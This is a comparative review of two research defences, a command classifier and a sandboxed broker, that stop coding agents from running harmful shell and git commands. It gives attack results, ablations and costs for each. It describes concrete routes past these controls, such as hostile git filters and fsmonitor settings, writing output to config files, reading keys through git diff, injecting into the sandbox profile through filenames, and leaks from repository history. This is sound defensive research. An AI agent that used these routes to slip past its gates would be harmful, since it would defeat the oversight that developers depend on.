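ShellPlan approved none of 4,174 attack commands under its read-only policies. Li had first confirmed that each command has a forbidden effect in Bash. The commands are less varied than the total makes them seem, because 2,685 are automatically generated mutations, 968 come from templates, and Li did not remove duplicates between the six test sets. Only 33 reproduce published vulnerabilities. Although there are only 55 tool-misuse commands, they are more relevant to git than the mutations are, because they test what permitted tools do with their arguments.

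A gate that refused every command would also wrongly approve nothing, so the checkers also need to be compared on how many harmless commands they escalate. ShellPlan escalated 12 of 161 read-only commands (7.5%) and approved none of 316 commands that are not read-only. Five of the eight vendors' checkers escalated at most 6 of the read-only commands, but each approved at least 12 of the others. Continue, Mistral Vibe and Codex escalated between 18 and 37 read-only commands and still approved between 2 and 18 of the others.

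Li also ran ten language models on tasks in which some steps were attacks. With no gate, 62 of 90 attack runs succeeded. A remote language model acting as judge reduced this to 6, and ShellPlan reduced it to 0. These runs are a useful check on the static tests because the models could rephrase a command after a refusal.

The frozen release still has one known gap. When the agent may write to the workspace, ShellPlan fails to recognise a git directory with symbolic links. Li's follow-up tests with hooks don't show that the developer is safe, because an editor or shell prompt that later ran git in that directory would act on any configuration the agent had written there. Li's statement about redirections doesn't rule this out either, because it relies on ShellPlan's test for git directories.

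### The argument for confinement

Confinement is sound for an effect if the kernel blocks that effect regardless of what made git attempt it. This argument doesn't require a list of git's options or configuration keys. It assumes that the kernel works correctly, the sandbox profile is at least as strict as the policy, and git runs inside the sandbox.

Commey doesn't offer a proof. He states five properties that ZTAC should have and tests them with attacks:

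- The agent can affect files, programs and the network only through the broker.
- The broker decides on the actual object behind a request, such as the file behind a link, and the operation fails if it reaches a different one. This holds only while nothing outside ZTAC changes the workspace.
- Code that a request starts must obey the broker's path rules or stricter ones.
- An approval permits one execution of the reviewed request.
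- Every well-formed request leaves a signed record, which the broker writes before the request has any effect.

When a repository is hostile, the most important property is the one about code that a request starts, because it covers any filter or file monitor that git launches. Commey trusts the kernel, the broker, the reviewer and the operator who writes the policy. He excludes attacks that break the sandbox, secrets encoded in permitted traffic, and cases where the agent persuades the reviewer to approve something harmful. He also excludes files already in the workspace that developer tools run independently of the agent, such as the image library's monitor script when the developer's editor calls git.

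A sandbox also enforces rules about paths, but the information a user wants to protect may exist in several places. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examines how to keep part of a research program's source code from a coding agent and lists fifteen ways the protected text could still reach the agent. One is through the repository's history, because Git can print an earlier version of a protected file from its object store, and a rule that names the file in the working tree doesn't match that request. The effect policy allows reading the repository, so this doesn't breach it. But ZTAC holds requests to read `.env`, which often contains passwords, and lets `git show` run without approval. If someone had once committed `.env`, the rule would probably not protect the committed copy.

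The program that writes the profile can also have bugs. In an early version of ZTAC, the broker copied the names of workspace files into the Seatbelt profile without safely escaping them. The agent could create a file whose name Seatbelt parsed as part of the profile, so that the kernel enforced looser restrictions on the next program the broker started. Commey fixed this by escaping every path and refusing control characters in direct requests, and he added the attack to his test suite. Command gates make the same kind of mistake when they parse a command differently from the shell, so a sandbox with a generated profile can still have parsing problems.

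### What happens when Commey removes a layer

Commey's *ablations* are the best evidence on how far the two approaches can replace each other. In each ablation, he removed one defence from ZTAC, or two that overlap, and reran all 74 attacks. The *git guard* is his set of git-specific measures, including option checks and pinned settings, so it combines some classification of arguments with neutralised configuration. The *program sandbox* is the profile applied to each program the broker starts.

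Without the git guard, one more attack succeeds than against full ZTAC. Without the program sandbox, two more succeed, and without both, five.

| Attack | Without the git guard | Without the program sandbox | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git show` overwrites the repository's configuration | succeeds | stopped | succeeds |
| A clean filter from the repository's configuration runs during `git add` | stopped | succeeds | succeeds |
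| `git diff` reads a private key outside the workspace | stopped | succeeds | succeeds |
| `git diff` empties a file outside the workspace | stopped | stopped | succeeds |
| A file monitor written into the configuration runs during `git status` | stopped | stopped | succeeds |

The sandbox does not stop the `git show` attack because its profile lets git write to the git directory. The git guard blocks the attack before git starts by rejecting the option that sends output to a file.

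Only the sandbox stops the filter and the read of the private key. No pinned setting covers the filter's name, and the key lies outside the directories the sandbox permits. The guard misses the read of the key because Commey's list of refused options omits the one that compares files outside a repository.

The guard and the sandbox each stop the remaining two attacks. The guard refuses the option that would write a file outside the workspace, and the sandbox forbids the write. The guard's value for `core.fsmonitor` takes precedence, which keeps the monitor from running, and the sandbox would block the program anyway.

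These results don't mean that each layer is always necessary. A sandbox profile that forbids all writes during inspection commands should also stop the `git show` attack. The guard could stop the private key from being read if Commey added one option to its list. The filter is harder for the guard to stop, because that would require something like ShellPlan's check of the repository's configuration, or a replacement git directory.

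The counts are a poor measure of how much each layer matters, because they depend on how many attacks of each kind Commey wrote. It is also not entirely clear what the git guard includes. The monitor attack begins with a write to the repository's configuration, so removing the guard apparently also removed ZTAC's ban on that write. Yet a planted hook still failed with both layers removed, and Commey doesn't explain what stopped it.

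Other ablations show that ZTAC's protection against deferred effects comes from rules about particular files and from a person who reviews the agent's edits. When Commey removed the path rules from the program sandbox but kept its other limits, seven more attacks succeeded, three of which planted files for later programs. When he removed the approval step, 18 more succeeded, including the five in which the agent plants such a file through its editing tool.

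### A design that refuses and neutralises

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system for controlling what language-model agents may do, combines the two approaches in another way. The model can only choose from a fixed set of operations, such as inspecting changes or managing branches, and the system constructs the git command. This removes most of the problem of parsing arguments.

Before running git, Zhang's system turns off the features that a caller can reliably disable: hooks, pagers, editors, external comparison programs, text converters and the on-demand fetching of missing objects. Like ShellPlan, it refuses to run the operation if the active configuration selects any filters, drivers, proxies or unsafe included files.

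In the image library, this should produce an error, because the attributes file and the local configuration together select the attacker's filter. ZTAC should return a status report, or an error if the attacker marked the filter as required. Zhang describes the design as command mediation, not an operating-system sandbox. If the agent may also run an interpreter such as Python, a script can start git directly with the user's full access. *Agent libOS* therefore recommends stronger isolation where that risk is unacceptable. Zhang's tests include git operations but don't compare the design with ShellPlan or ZTAC.

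### Six routes and three kinds of defence

The table below compares a classifier with positive lists, neutralised configuration without a sandbox, and a sandbox with neither. The entries on classification follow ShellPlan, and those on neutralisation follow ZTAC's environment and pinned settings. The sandbox column assumes a profile that matches the effect policy, except where it mentions ZTAC.

| Attack route | Classification | Neutralisation | Sandbox |
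|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, such as an option that writes a file | escalates any option that is not on the list | no protection without a separate check of the arguments | blocks forbidden reads, writes and connections; ZTAC's wider profile lets git change its own configuration |
| Fixed-name setting, such as `core.fsmonitor` | escalates | overrides the setting, and git still answers | blocks the program or limits what it can do |
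| Repository-named setting, such as a clean filter | escalates, because the key is not on the list | misses filters; git's own options turn off text converters and external comparison programs | blocks the program or limits what it can do |
| Environment | refuses risky assignments in the command, but trusts inherited variables | starts git with only the variables the caller set | limits the effects of whatever a variable changes |
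| Deferred effect | refuses commands that would write the file; leaves hostile files already on the disk | protects only the current run | blocks the write; leaves hostile files already on the disk |
| Race | exposed if another process can write between the check and the run | overrides of fixed-name settings still hold | holds, because the kernel checks each access as it happens |

"Escalates" in this table means that the classifier hands the decision to a person. This meets the definition of soundness because the gate itself lets nothing through. The developer with the image library would get a prompt for each `git status` until the configuration changed. ShellPlan doesn't add its own sandbox, so a developer who approved the command and ran it normally would start the monitor script. With both neutralisation and a sandbox, the developer would usually get an answer without a prompt.

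### What ShellPlan costs

Li replayed recorded agent sessions to see how much ordinary work ShellPlan would approve. In 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems taken from open-source projects, ShellPlan approved 343 of the 456 read-only steps (75%), slightly more than Codex's checker. In another 12 sessions with the agent OpenHands, ShellPlan approved none of the 108 read-only steps.

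Every command in the OpenHands sessions began with `cd`, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Unless a vendor adds support for `cd`, users of an agent that works this way would have to approve every command, and few users would leave the check on.

The number of tasks completed under a gate also depends on the language model, because the model has to find another way to do the work after a refusal. In Li's ten-model test, no person was available to approve anything, and four of the ten harmless tasks deliberately included requests for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. The six most capable models still finished 56 of 60 harmless runs, compared with all 60 without a gate. The four smaller models finished 18 of 40, compared with 33 without a gate.

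ShellPlan adds a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task that includes a shell command. Li gives no separate time for git commands, which also have to wait for the configuration queries. The queries should take longer in a project with many submodules, since ShellPlan queries each one.

ShellPlan can also produce wrong output, because it replaces the shell for the commands it approves. Of 434 commands it approved from a public collection of Bash examples, one produced different output than it would in Bash because ShellPlan didn't pass piped input to a nested command. Nothing unsafe happened, but an agent would have read the wrong output.

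### What ZTAC costs

Commey tested ZTAC on 46 single operations in a small Python project, and it completed 43. The completed operations included `git status`, `git diff`, staging and reviewed commits. The three failures involved starting a subprocess, creating a Python virtual environment (a directory with a project's own interpreter and packages), and reading environment configuration through Python. ZTAC asked for approval eight times, and a simulated reviewer approved every request.

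Without the program sandbox, ZTAC completed only 35 operations because it had to refuse all interpreters. For tools like Python, the sandbox makes the system more useful as well as safer.

ZTAC did worse on multi-step workflows, finishing 4 of 7. The failures involved a virtual environment, a build that starts other programs, and a commit that includes all changes to tracked files without staging them first. Only the commit failure concerns git, and the agent can avoid it by staging the files explicitly. The allowlist with a common sandbox completed all 46 operations and all 7 workflows, so the failures come from ZTAC's stricter rules.

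Most of the work that either system blocks has little to do with inspecting a repository. A vendor that applied either design only to git would probably block less work than these totals suggest, though neither Li nor Commey measured this.

ZTAC takes 4.0 milliseconds to handle a request that does nothing. About 3.6 of those are for authentication, which includes saving a record to disk so that nobody can replay the request. `git status` takes 12.0 milliseconds, up from 2.5 without ZTAC. The program sandbox accounts for about 5.1 of the extra 9.5 milliseconds, and the broker for the rest. A developer would hardly notice the delay next to the time a language model takes to produce the command. Large repositories may be slower, because the search for hard links takes longer with more files, and the broker handles only one request at a time.

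The rates of 12 in 161 for ShellPlan and 8 in 46 for Commey's system don't show which would interrupt a developer more, because the tests differ. Li chose harmless commands for the ShellPlan test, so all 12 escalations were needless. Commey's workload includes commits and edits to sensitive files, which his policy is meant to hold for review.

### What the numbers cannot settle

Both papers are preprints by a single author who designed the system, wrote or selected the attacks and ran the tests. They also differ in almost everything that would affect a comparison:

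| | ShellPlan | ZTAC |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Linux | macOS |
| Git version | 2.43.0 | 2.54.0 (Apple's build) |
| What the attacker controls | text the agent reads and files in the workspace | the whole agent process, and files placed in the workspace beforehand |
| Main attack set | 4,174 shell commands | 74 attacks with defined goals |
| What counts as a failure | the gate approves a command that has a forbidden effect | the attacker reaches the goal |

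We can't rank the designs by comparing ShellPlan's 0 of 4,174 with ZTAC's 2 of 74. The two attacks that succeed against ZTAC send a secret to an approved server, a kind of harm that Li's threat model excludes. ShellPlan's tests include thousands of variations in shell syntax, which matter little to ZTAC because its broker receives a program and a list of arguments instead of a line of shell text.

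Neither author tested the other's system, and Li's paper, the later of the two, doesn't cite Commey's. Nobody seems to have independently replicated either paper's results or published a reply. Commey has released his code, attacks and raw results, with a script that repeats the experiments on a Mac. Li plans to release ShellPlan after the disclosure period, so for now outsiders can repeat only Commey's experiments.

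Replication would be worthwhile because both authors kept finding faults in their own systems. Commey found eight in ZTAC that his existing attack suite had missed, and he writes that he kept finding new aliases, or other names an attacker could use to reach a protected object, as he extended the suite. For git, an informative experiment would run both systems on the same hostile repositories with the same version of git, and record every program start, file change, connection, prompt and wrong status report.
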